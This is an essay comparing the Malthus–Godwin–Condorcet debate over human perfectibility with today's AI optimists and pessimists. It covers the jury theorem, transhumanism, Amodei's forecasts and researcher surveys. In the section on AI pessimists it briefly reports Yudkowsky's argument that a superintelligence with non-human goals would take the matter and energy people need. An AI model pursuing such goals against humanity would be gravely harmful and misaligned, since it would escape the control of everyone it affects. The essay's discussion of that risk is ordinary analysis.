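# The Malthus–Godwin–Condorcet Debate and Arguments over AI Utopia and Doom

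## What Condorcet, Godwin and Malthus argued

In the 1790s, the Marquis de Condorcet in France and William Godwin in England argued that human beings and their societies could keep improving without any foreseeable limit, a view called perfectibilism. Thomas Robert Malthus replied in 1798 that population growth made such improvement impossible. The exchange comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because its two sides resemble AI optimists and pessimists. The optimists want advanced AI built and expect it to bring abundance, health and longer lives. The pessimists think it likely to end in catastrophe unless people stop or change its development. Most writers who draw the comparison discuss either Condorcet and Godwin or Malthus, but not both sides.

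### Condorcet's tenth epoch

Condorcet was a mathematician, an official of the Academy of Sciences and a supporter of the revolution of 1789. When the revolutionaries turned against him, he went into hiding to escape an arrest warrant and wrote the book that English readers usually call the *Sketch*. The book, whose early English title was *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, came out in 1795, the year after he died in a prison cell. Nobody knows whether the cause was illness, murder or suicide.

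The book divides history into epochs, and the tenth, *Future Progress of Man*, is a forecast. Condorcet defended forecasting by analogy with the natural sciences. He argued that if constant laws govern the rest of nature, they should also govern the growth of human faculties, so past improvement is evidence about future improvement. On that evidence he hoped for equality between nations, growing equality within each nation, and the improvement of human beings themselves.

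Condorcet's forecast rests on science and education improving each other. As a science advances, its practitioners find shorter proofs and more general statements, so students can learn more with the same effort. Better teaching then produces more people who can advance the science. As an example, Condorcet said that a young man leaving school in his own day might know more mathematics than Newton had learned by study or discovered by genius. He also saw a great deal of untapped talent, estimating that even in the most enlightened countries scarcely one in fifty naturally gifted people received the instruction they needed.

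Condorcet also used the loop to answer the objection that knowledge must one day exceed what a mind can hold. He replied that the mind need not grow. "The energy, the real extent of the human intellect may remain the same", he wrote, while its instruments and language improve. The instruments he had in mind were a system of tables that would let a reader grasp the connections among many facts at a glance, and a universal symbolic language that people would learn along with each science, as they learn algebra.

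At the end of the chapter, Condorcet suggested that the human body might improve as well. Medicine, better food and housing, and an end to both extreme poverty and enormous wealth would lengthen life until people died only from accidents or slow decay, and the span before that decay would have "no assignable limit". He denied that anyone would become immortal, and he gave "indefinite" two possible meanings. The average lifespan might rise for ever towards a limit that it never crosses, though nobody can say what that limit is, or it might eventually exceed any given number of years. Condorcet thought that nobody yet knew enough to tell which was true.

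Condorcet raised the population problem himself, three years before Malthus. He reasoned that better farming would feed more people from the same land and that comfortable people would have more children, so the population might eventually outgrow its food supply and leave society swinging between good times and bad. He thought this very remote, and that nobody could judge how much food people would be able to produce by then. If the limit did arrive, he argued, people would already have shed the superstitions that distort sexual morality, and would understand that their duty to the unborn was to give them happiness, not mere existence. They would therefore have fewer children, and the population would stop growing at the limit without anyone dying early. Condorcet put this so discreetly that Malthus professed not to understand it, then guessed that he meant either promiscuity, which people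 then believed prevented conception, or "something else as unnatural", presumably birth control.

### Godwin on reason and a full earth

Godwin was a former Dissenting minister who had lost his faith and turned to writing. His *Enquiry concerning Political Justice* appeared in February 1793. Reisman writes in *William Godwin and Thomas Robert Malthus* (2024) that it deeply affected the British intelligentsia. The book cost three guineas, and the story goes that the prime minister, William Pitt, saw no need to prosecute because a book at that price could do little harm among people who did not have three shillings to spare.

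Godwin held that people are born without innate principles and that impressions form their character. He therefore saw vice as a kind of error, which people abandon once someone states the truth clearly enough. *William Godwin*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the rest of his system to the independence of private judgment. People who reason for themselves reach truth and through it virtue, so anything that inhibits their reasoning should be abolished. Government inhibits it by force. Marriage inhibits it by holding two people to a mistake they made when young, and in *Political Justice* Godwin called it "the worst of all laws". He also rejected ordinary property, because he thought a thing rightly belongs to the person who most needs it. He wanted no violence and expected argument to bring about these changes. He thought some people then living might see government and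 war partly disappear.

He expected most manual labour to disappear as well. Of the mills and steam engines of his day, he asked, "Who shall say where this species of improvement must stop?" He suggested that a plough might one day work a field without supervision.

Godwin knew the population objection from Robert Wallace, a Scottish minister. In *Various Prospects of Mankind, Nature and Providence* (1761), Wallace recommended common ownership as the cure for most social evils, but then gave up the scheme because it would lead to overpopulation. Godwin answered that this danger was very remote. He argued that three quarters of the habitable globe was uncultivated and that the rest could yield immeasurably more. Population might grow for "myriads of centuries" before the earth was full, so there was ample time to find a remedy. He thought it absurd to refuse a great benefit now for fear that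 people would become too happy and therefore, in the distant future, too numerous.

After this main reply, Godwin added what he called "a deviation into the land of conjecture" about what the remedy might be. He reported Benjamin Franklin's guess that mind would one day become omnipotent over matter, and asked why that should not include the matter of our own bodies. Thoughts already quicken the heart, he argued, and good news sometimes dispels an illness. With enough cheerfulness, clarity and attention, people might bring the involuntary processes of the body under the will and so put off ageing. He admitted that this was a long way off, since people would have to abolish sleep before they could abolish death. Meanwhile, cultivated minds would lose their taste for sensual pleasure. By the time the earth could hold no more people, its inhabitants would have no motive to reproduce. They would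 be "a people of men, and not of children", and would "perhaps be immortal".

This passage is easy to attack, and Godwin insisted that his system did not depend on it. By the third edition he had placed a more sober argument before the one about the uncultivated globe. He wrote in the revised *Political Justice* that population tends to find its own level. In America, where food is easy to get and wages are high, people marry early and welcome large families. In much of Europe, low pay makes people afraid to marry. A few months later Malthus, who cited the third edition by page, described almost the same behaviour and drew a far darker conclusion from it.

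### Malthus's two ratios

Malthus, a young clergyman, began writing *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) after a conversation about one of Godwin's later essays. Only the first edition was anonymous. Malthus asked his readers to grant two postulates: that people need food, and that "the passion between the sexes" is necessary and will stay much as it is. The second was aimed at Godwin's conjecture that sexual desire might die out. Malthus agreed that humanity had come a long way from the savage state, but he could find no progress towards the extinction of sexual desire in several thousand years.

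Malthus next compared how fast population and food could grow. In the United States, where land was plentiful and people married young, the population had doubled every twenty-five years, and he took that as the rate of unchecked growth. He considered this cautious because the population of the American back settlements had doubled in fifteen. For food, he assumed that Britain could, with great effort, increase its output every twenty-five years by as much as it produced in 1798, though he thought this far too generous. On these assumptions, population grows by multiplication (his "geometrical ratio") and food only by addition (his "arithmetical ratio"). If 7 million people start with just enough to eat, then after *n* periods of twenty-five years there would be 7 × 2ⁿ million people and food for 7 × (*n* + 1) million.

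| Years from the start | Population (millions) | Food for (millions) | Unprovided for (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 | 77 |

Malthus applied the same calculation to the whole earth, so that emigration from Britain would not affect the result. The ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10 after 225 years and 4,096 to 13 after 300.

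Malthus used the table to show that something must already be holding population down, and must always have done so. He did not mean it as a forecast, and said plainly that the 77 million could never exist, because people cannot live without food. Under his principle of population, unchecked population grows faster than food, so misery or restraint has to keep it down. Wallace, Condorcet and Godwin had all placed the difficulty in the distant future, when the whole earth would be cultivated like a garden, but Malthus placed it in the present. He accepted Condorcet's picture of a society swinging between good and bad times, and disagreed only about when this would begin.

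Malthus called anything that keeps population down to the food supply a check. Preventive checks lower births, as when a labourer earning eighteen pence a day hesitates to marry because he would have to divide among four or five people what barely supports one. Positive checks raise deaths, mainly among the children of the poor. Malthus noticed that farm labourers' sons were often so stunted that they looked fourteen or fifteen when they were eighteen or nineteen. In 1798 he claimed that every check amounts to misery or vice. He thought delayed marriage was itself a form of unhappiness and drove people to prostitution and other vices.

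The same reasoning yields a theory of wages. Suppose food for seven million people has to feed seven and a half or eight million. There are now more labourers than jobs, so wages fall while food prices rise, and people put off marrying. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to cultivate new land, and the food supply catches up. Labourers become tolerably comfortable again, their families grow, and the cycle restarts. Wages thus keep returning towards a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of keeping a worker alive and working.

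Malthus had figures showing that New England's population grew from 21,200 settlers in 1643 to half a million in 1760. For food, he only appealed to what anyone who knew the soil would concede. America was an awkward case for him because its food supply had kept pace with its doubling population for over a century. He explained this with the image of a reservoir fed by a moderate stream. Settlers on empty land draw down the reservoir, and can do so faster as their numbers grow, but once all the fertile land is occupied, only the stream remains. This is a reasonable account of land, but it leaves open how much the stream could grow with better methods. Malthus had no data on that question, and the next two centuries would severely test his view.

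### The collapse of Godwin's society

Malthus then supposed that Britain had become the society Godwin wanted and worked out what would follow. War has ended, the great cities have emptied, and people live in clean, airy houses. They share the farm work and divide the produce according to need. Couples form and part freely, nobody worries about feeding children, and hardly one woman in a hundred reaches twenty-three without a family. Malthus thought no society could favour population growth more, yet he still assumed that the population would take twenty-five years to double.

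The arrangement survives the first twenty-five years on a mostly vegetable diet. During the next twenty-five, the population grows toward 28 million, but there is only enough food for 21 million. People pick the corn before it is ripe or hide more than their share. Mothers of large families no longer receive provisions. Without plenty to sustain it, benevolence disappears, and within fifty years every vice that Godwin blamed on bad institutions has returned, even though the society had no such institutions. If the population doubled every fifteen years instead, Malthus wrote, the system could not last thirty, so it would still fail by the second doubling.

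The rest of the story matters more to Malthus's case than the dates. The frightened citizens hold a convention. To get more food grown, they divide the land and protect each man's stock, with the death penalty if necessary. To limit births, they make each man responsible for his own children, which amounts to marriage. Children born after the division find that everything already has an owner, and those without land must work for those who have it. The country ends up with property, marriage, proprietors and labourers, much as before. Godwin had treated these institutions as the cause of want, but in Malthus's story people create them in response to it. If Malthus was right, enlightened argument could not remove them for long.

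Malthus's story assumes that nobody in this reasonable community decides to have fewer children until hunger forces them to. Yet Godwin's citizens are supposed to govern themselves by foresight, and Condorcet had said outright that such people would limit their families. Malthus dismissed Condorcet's suggestion as destructive of "virtue and purity of manners". This is a moral objection to the means, and neither it nor Malthus's arithmetic shows that the means would fail.

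### Small-headed sheep

Malthus had another, less famous argument against Condorcet that did not depend on food. He argued that even if nobody can say where improvement will stop, it does not follow that it will never stop. Cattle breeders, he had heard, had a maxim that they could refine a trait as far as they liked, because some offspring always have more of the desired quality than their parents. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and small legs. If the maxim were true, they could keep breeding until the heads and legs shrank to nothing. That is absurd, so there must be a limit. Malthus could not say exactly where it was, but he was sure the head and legs would never become as small as a rat's. Likewise, he argued, no gardener has seen the finest possible carnation, but none will ever grow one the size of a cabbage.

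The logic is sound, because a quantity can increase at every step and still stay below a fixed bound. For example, the sequence 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on rises forever without reaching 2. So a record of steady improvement does not prove that improvement is unlimited.

This argument is weaker against Condorcet than Malthus supposed, however. Condorcet used "indefinite" in two senses, one of which was a rise towards a limit that nobody can locate, and he had said that he did not know which sense applied. He did assert that average lifespan would keep increasing, and on this point the dispute was more about evidence than logic. Malthus denied even that increase, and doubted whether there had been "the smallest perceptible advance in the natural duration of human life" since records began.

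Malthus's disagreement with Godwin was more fundamental, because it concerned what counts as evidence about the future. Godwin had argued that it was presumptuous to call a power impossible just because nobody had observed it yet. The savages of ancient Europe would have found the prediction of eclipses as incredible as perpetual youth. Malthus replied that, once we leave past experience behind, "any one supposition is then just as good as another". Someone might as well predict that men will turn into ostriches, and he ought first to show that their necks are getting longer. Malthus did expect great discoveries, particularly in physics. But a savage would be as astonished by a watch as by a perpetual motion machine, and inventors had built only the watch. Telescopes had once seemed endlessly improvable, until their makers ran into a shrinking field of view, failing light and a magnified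 atmosphere. His rule was to extend existing trends and expect them to meet obstacles. The rule protects against fantasy but misses anything without precedent. Malthus accepted this limitation, saying that a man who foretold such a discovery without evidence would deserve the name of prophet, but not of philosopher.

### The Poor Laws, moral restraint and Godwin's replies

Malthus applied his theory to the political debate over England's Poor Laws, under which parishes taxed their residents to support the poor. This relief cost nearly £3 million a year, yet the distress continued, as Malthus thought one should expect. He imagined the rich topping up every labourer's pay from eighteen pence a day to five shillings. The country would have no more meat than before, so buyers would bid the price up from six or seven pence a pound to two or three shillings, and hardly anyone would eat better.

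Malthus also thought poor relief did harm. It let people marry with no prospect of supporting a family, which added mouths without adding food, and the food workhouse inmates ate left less for labourers outside. He at first approved of Pitt's proposal to pay a shilling a week for every child after the third, but changed his mind for these reasons. He wanted Parliament to abolish parish relief, pay premiums for farming new land, and keep county workhouses with hard fare for extreme cases. "Dependent poverty ought to be held disgraceful", he wrote, hard as that might be on individuals. He similarly objected that Condorcet's plan for insurance funds to support the old, widows and orphans would remove the spur to work by guaranteeing support.

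In 1803 Malthus published a second edition about four times as long. Reisman places the idea of "moral restraint" in this second *Essay*, meaning putting off marriage until one can support a family and staying chaste in the meantime. In 1798 Malthus had based his case against perfectibilism on the claim that every check on population was a form of misery or vice, but moral restraint is neither. Once he accepted it as a check, the principle of population no longer ruled out a comfortable society, but made comfort depend on how people behaved. Condorcet had said something similar, though he relied on a change in sexual morals rather than late marriage. Malthus did not expect many people to live up to his ideal.

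Godwin replied to Malthus twice. His first reply, *Thoughts Occasioned by the Perusal of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), answered several critics, among them "the Author of an Essay On Population". In 1793 Godwin had left the remedy for overpopulation to posterity, but he now proposed expedients against it. The clergyman and wit Sydney Smith, reviewing the work for the *Edinburgh Review*, welcomed Godwin's retreat on other matters and had begun to hope for a "radical cure", until the pages on population persuaded him that this was a "case for life". Malthus gave the reply its own chapter in a later edition of his *Essay*.

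The second reply, Godwin's *Of Population* (1820), was a book about "the Power of Increase in the Numbers of Mankind", as its subtitle put it. Godwin argued that depopulation could be a danger too. His example was Hispaniola, where, by the figures he used, the population fell from three million in 1492 to 60,000, then 14,000, and finally none. Malthus had written in 1798 that countries soon recover their losses from war and plague if they have food and room, but Hispaniola's people never recovered, even though the island had enough room.

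## Condorcet and Godwin as forerunners of AI optimism

Writers who trace AI optimism back to the 1790s mostly rely on two short passages: the end of Condorcet's *Sketch*, on longer lives and better minds, and Godwin's conjecture about immortality. Some read these passages as an early forecast of runaway intelligence, and others as the origin of transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology.

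### Condorcet's jury theorem

Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, makes the boldest claim for Condorcet, that he was the first person to model an intelligence explosion mathematically. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which people or machines use greater intelligence to produce still greater intelligence. The idea is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could design a better machine, which would then design a better one in turn.

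Prasad's evidence comes from Condorcet's 1785 treatise on majority voting, which contains a result now called the jury theorem. Suppose *n* people vote on whether a statement is true. Each votes honestly, judges independently of the others, and has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as *n* grows.

For example, if three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than a single voter, because it can still be right when one voter is wrong. For a larger odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every *k* above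 *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% of the time | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |

At 40% the result reverses, and a larger group is more reliably wrong.

Prasad reads much of Condorcet's politics as an attempt to meet the theorem's conditions. Universal schooling raises *p*, and universal suffrage raises *n*. Condorcet wanted people to vote by post because large meetings produce factions, and voters who follow a faction stop judging independently. If a thousand people all copy one leader, they are right exactly as often as the leader.

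Prasad calls the approach to certainty "Condorcet's singularity", but the gains shrink as voters are added, which is very little like an explosion. If each voter is right 60% of the time, going from 11 voters to 101 raises the majority's chance of being right by about 23 percentage points, and after that no number of extra voters can add more than about two. The theorem also applies only to a single question that somebody has already asked. A large crowd might judge very reliably whether a proof is sound, but somebody still has to think of the proof.

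The acceleration comes from a feedback loop that Prasad describes in words. Groups that decide better will improve their schools, which raises *p*, and their technology and health, which raises *n*, so their next decisions are better still. This is close to Condorcet's own account of science and education improving each other. But the acceleration depends on how much *p* rises in each round, which nobody in this argument specifies. If each round brings half the improvement of the one before, the total can never exceed twice the first improvement. Condorcet promised "further developments and proofs" in a larger work, but he died before he could write it and left no mathematical model connecting his theorem to his version of the loop.

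Whether Condorcet forecast an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Prasad defines it broadly, as accelerating growth of knowledge and technology that radically changes humanity, and Condorcet's forecast fits that well enough. Condorcet also wondered whether education might improve the body's organisation, and with it the mental faculties. His forecast does not fit Good's narrower idea, because no mind in it designs a better mind. Condorcet had even said that the loop could continue if human intellect stayed the same.

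Prasad also suggests a use for Condorcet in value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values. Condorcet thought that science could assign probabilities to moral claims as well as factual ones. One person could be much less sure of a moral claim than of a theorem, but combining many people's judgments might make some moral claims fairly certain. The bottom row of the table gives a reason for caution, because pooling helps only if people are right about moral questions more often than not and judge independently of one another. It is hard to see how anyone would check either condition.

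### Godwin's immortals

The literary scholar Galluzzo, in *The Singularity in the 1790s*, makes a similar claim about Godwin, but as a criticism. The Singularity is the predicted point at which accelerating technology changes human life beyond recognition. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, its best-known proponent, expects people to merge with their machines and live as long as they want. Galluzzo finds the same dream in Godwin's sleepless, sexless and perhaps immortal people. He points to a passage in which Godwin reasons that, if we can have 320 successive ideas in a second, we might one day learn to carry on many mental processes at once. Galluzzo thinks such a being resembles a supercomputer.

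Galluzzo's deeper complaint is that the young Godwin made reason a standard people had to meet rather than a means of serving them. His example is Godwin's notorious thought experiment, in which Archbishop Fénelon's palace is on fire and a rescuer can save either Fénelon, whose writings will improve thousands of readers, or his chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's mother. Galluzzo reads the chambermaid and the mother as symbols of bodily life, which Godwin wanted people to transcend through reason. He sees the same contempt for the body in the Silicon Valley billionaires who now pursue immortality.

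This describes Godwin's hopes fairly, but the means he had in mind do not fit a technological Singularity. In 1793 he expected people to master their bodies through mental effort. Galluzzo notes that Godwin gave mechanical invention a larger role in the revised *Political Justice*, but Godwin valued machines mainly because they would end drudgery, and he left the thinking to people. He also called the whole passage a conjecture and said his system could do without it. If Godwin could give up immortality and keep the rest, that weakens Galluzzo's larger thesis that radical politics and dreams of technological mastery were "entwined, from the very start".

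Galluzzo also argues that Godwin and Malthus had more in common than either would have liked. Both, he says, treated sex and population as things to control, Godwin by outgrowing desire and Malthus by self-restraint. This fits the Malthus of 1803, who recommended chaste delay, better than the Malthus of 1798, who thought that delaying marriage mostly led to vice. Galluzzo is more convincing when he compares their explanations of progress. Godwin attributed it to reason and Malthus to want, arguing near the end of his *Essay* that bodily needs first roused people to think. In both accounts progress happens more or less by itself, and Galluzzo objects that they leave out the profit motive and the struggle to discipline labour, which in his view decided what people invented and who gained from it. The two explanations still differ greatly, because if want drives invention, a society that abolished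 want would stop inventing, which strengthens Malthus's argument against utopia.

Galluzzo prefers the older Godwin. After the death of his wife, Mary Wollstonecraft, and the quarrel with Malthus, Godwin wrote a novel, *St. Leon*, about an alchemist who sacrifices his family for immortality. In 1809 he proposed marking the graves of the illustrious dead, because he had come to think people's attachment to a friend's physical remains was worth honouring. In the preface he reaffirmed the anarchism of *Political Justice*. Galluzzo draws from this a political programme he calls "decelerationist" socialism, which would keep the demand for equality, give up endless growth, and build a good society within the limits that a warming planet imposes. He objects to people who make the machine the measure of human life, not to technology as such.

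Godwin's work does not give the programme enough support. He wrote *Of Population* largely to show that Malthus had exaggerated how fast people multiply, which is closer to denying that the limit is near than to accepting it. Galluzzo also dismisses "decoupling", the idea that economies can grow while doing less environmental damage, as rhetoric, but he offers no figures on emissions or materials to show that they can't. Nor does he estimate the harm that slowing down could do. Condorcet put medicine and equality in the same programme because he thought poor people died early for lack of both, and a socialist who wants slower technical progress has to explain what would happen to patients who need new treatments.

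### The ancestry of transhumanism

Henry-James Meiring, in a 2021 article for the University of Queensland, traces transhumanism "directly" to Condorcet and Godwin. He quotes Condorcet's hope that the human lifespan might have no assignable limit, and a 1782 speech in which Condorcet predicted that as science advanced "the human mind will seem to grow and its limits to recede". Transhumanists do share hopes with both men, but Meiring overstates how much. He says Condorcet expected immortality, which Condorcet explicitly denied. He also describes Godwin's future people as disembodied, although Godwin wanted them to govern their bodies.

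Meiring's most surprising claim is that both men "believed these radical transitions would occur in their own lifetime". He gives no quotation for it, and the texts contradict it. Condorcet set no date, and Godwin thought the earth would not be full for myriads of centuries. Meiring may have drawn the idea from Godwin's hope that some people then living might see government and war partly disappear, but that hope was about politics, not ageing. The mistake undermines Meiring's conclusion that the critics were right because more than 200 years have passed and nobody is immortal. A wait of 200 years proves very little against a forecast with no date, or one measured in thousands of centuries.

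*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) gives Condorcet only two short passages and Godwin none, although Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and had reason to want distinguished ancestors for transhumanism. The first passage lists Condorcet with Newton, Hobbes, Locke and Kant among the thinkers who laid the basis for "rational humanism". The second quotes his speculation about lifespan at greater length than Meiring does, and includes the sentence in which Condorcet concedes that man "will not become immortal". The other ancestors Bostrom names range from the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and the alchemists to Francis Bacon, Darwin and the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who in 1923 forecast genetic improvement and artificial wombs. Prasad credits Condorcet with the intelligence explosion, but Bostrom says that Good first stated it clearly. The texts support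 Bostrom's more cautious account better than Prasad's. Condorcet belongs to a broad tradition that transhumanists inherited, but that does not make him their founder.

### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set out an AI optimist's hopes in enough detail to compare them with Condorcet's point by point. He predicted that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Medicine would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths and cases by perhaps 95%, and double the human lifespan to 150. After that, he thought, treatments might improve fast enough for most people now alive to live as long as they want, though he offered no guarantee that biology allows it. Condorcet expressed much the same hopes, with similar caveats.

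Condorcet and Amodei also both conclude that science is short of able minds. Condorcet thought that most natural talent went to waste for lack of schooling, so he wanted to teach more people. Amodei argues that a tiny number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, make the discoveries on which the rest of biology depends, and that many of these discoveries come years late. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei wants to supply the missing minds by building what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

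This changes the role of equality. For Condorcet, equality helps produce progress, because every child who goes to school may add to science and because ending extreme poverty itself lengthens life. Amodei expects AI to make the discoveries, but he is less confident that people will then share the benefits. He guesses that perhaps half of the health gains could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He also expects that in the long run AI may become so cheap and capable that the present economy no longer makes sense. He suggests that a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer, but admits that nobody has worked out the rest. Condorcet did not face this problem, because the progress he imagined needed a growing number of educated people.

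Amodei's view of government is nearly the opposite of Godwin's. Godwin expected the state to wither as people learned to reason. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace by itself, and wants a coalition of democracies to use it to gain military superiority and to share its benefits with countries that support them. He still believes that ordinary intuitions about fairness, followed to their conclusion, lead to democracy and "Enlightenment values", and that humanity was already moving that way. Condorcet would have agreed, though Amodei illustrates the point with a science-fiction novel by Iain M. Banks.

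Amodei is also more reserved about runaway intelligence than Prasad's Condorcet. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year.

Even so, he differs most from the writers of the 1790s in his timescale, and his later statements bring the date closer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), published in June, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for only another year or two. Adding his 5 to 10 years gives a date between about 2032 and 2038. In November he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as quoted in the blogger Reece's *Disease relics* (2026). He was more cautious in the essay,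 where he expected some rare cancers to persist and thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay's timetable also depended on powerful AI arriving first. The November remark comes from a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which is a reason to prefer the essay as a guide to what he thinks.

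In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still expressed doubt, calling the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" and saying it was deeply unclear whether human institutions were mature enough to handle it. Condorcet, writing in hiding from a revolution he had supported, had at least as much reason to doubt human institutions, but he did not expect knowledge itself to be the danger.

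### Resemblance and evidence

The similarities between these texts are good evidence that people have long hoped for the same things. They are weaker evidence that the later writers got their hopes from the earlier ones, because two people can look at a century of improving medicine and hope for more without having read each other. Bostrom had clearly read some Condorcet, but Prasad himself describes the contributions of Good, Kurzweil and the others as independent, and notes that Condorcet's treatise on voting still has no complete English translation.

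Having a forerunner in Condorcet or Godwin does not make a forecast more or less likely to come true. Amodei calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to about 75, and another doubling gives 150. But the same figures also describe a gain of 35 years, and another 35 gives only 110. The first calculation uses Malthus's geometric ratio and the second his arithmetic one, and the past century alone cannot settle which is right. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (2026) extends the global trend arithmetically, adding a quarter of a year each year. It reaches 91 by 2100 and 150 only in the middle of the twenty-fourth century, and considers even that almost certainly a fantasy.

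Amodei concedes that most of the past gain in lifespan came from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and that slowing ageing is a different task. He cites some evidence on ageing that Condorcet lacked when he wrote the *Sketch*. He says existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years. This evidence is relevant to whether people can reach 150, but it doesn't show that they can.

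## Who takes Malthus's part in the AI debate

Malthus argued against Godwin that plenty would not last, because it would increase the population until food ran short and people were in want again. Three groups in the AI debate resemble him in some way. AI pessimists expect the technology to destroy the benefits it is supposed to bring. Limits sceptics expect data, energy, diminishing returns or slow adoption to hold back AI's abilities or its effects. Some economists apply the principle of population to AI workers, which can multiply much faster than people.

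### AI pessimists

The best-known AI pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He states his conclusion in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence, a machine better than people at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to make such a machine pursue human goals, and that one with other goals would take the matter and energy people need to live. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe. It lists Yudkowsky's as almost 100%, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's as about 50% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's as zero.

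Unlike Malthus, who did not believe in the powers that Godwin imagined, Yudkowsky believes that machines will gain enormous powers if people keep building them, partly because he expects AI to improve itself. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought he was wrong about how self-improvement would work, and a published conversation between the two begins with that disagreement. Other pessimists share Yudkowsky's premise. In September 2026 a group of AI pioneers and executives warned that the world was not ready for an intelligence explosion, as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

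Yudkowsky's argument resembles the first part of Malthus's, since in both of them success causes the disaster, but scarcity plays no role in Yudkowsky's. Unlike extinction, Malthus's disaster corrects itself. Hunger reduces the population until there is enough food again, and Godwin's society ends up much like the England of 1798. Malthus also thought no institution could overcome the principle of population, while Yudkowsky thinks people can avoid the catastrophe by not building the machine.

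Many pessimists want the transformed future as much as the optimists do. In *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that if it is good to save a child's life, it is good to save a life at any age. This is close to Condorcet's idea of a lifespan with no assignable limit. Malthus wished for this kind of future too, writing of the perfectibilists' hopes, "I ardently wish for such happy improvements." He and Yudkowsky differ over whether the power to bring those improvements about will ever exist.

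A debate held by Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, shows how much the two camps can have in common. The speakers were Yudkowsky, the philosopher Max More, the researcher Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, whose invitation to the event, *AI and Human Change* (2025), described them as "four longtime friends with different views". According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Yudkowsky held that a superintelligence built as a black box would kill everyone. More replied that too much caution could also be fatal, and Sandberg thought that several imperfect layers of defence might be enough. Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, by a self-declared transhumanist, explains More's point that everyone now alive is dying of age and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, might save them.

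A rough calculation shows what divides More from Yudkowsky. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. If AGI would end all those deaths, and only people alive today count, a year's delay is justified when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is so great that stopping easily meets this threshold. More has to argue either that the danger is small or that waiting would do little to reduce it. Godwin and Malthus faced no such trade-off, because neither thought that improvement might kill everyone.

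Yudkowsky's debate with the computer scientist Mark Miller followed a similar pattern. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's notice, both men want a future in which AI benefits humanity. Miller proposed addressing the risk by spreading power widely and preserving human institutions as AI develops.

### Hope and fear in the surveys

Surveys suggest that this mixture of hope and fear is common among AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. They found that 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists, about a third of everyone surveyed, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of those who leaned towards pessimism, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, concluded that "high hopes and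 dire concerns are usually found together".

These numbers depend heavily on the wording of the question. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across wordings. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would beat humans at every task by 2047, but did not give an even chance that every occupation would be fully automatable until 2116. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, arguing that it treats them as prophets and hides their uncertainty.

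In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. 87% thought the benefits of AI at least matched the risks. This is good evidence about researchers' priorities, but it does not contradict Grace's survey, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues also report a survey of 2,352 scientists by Bao and others, in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

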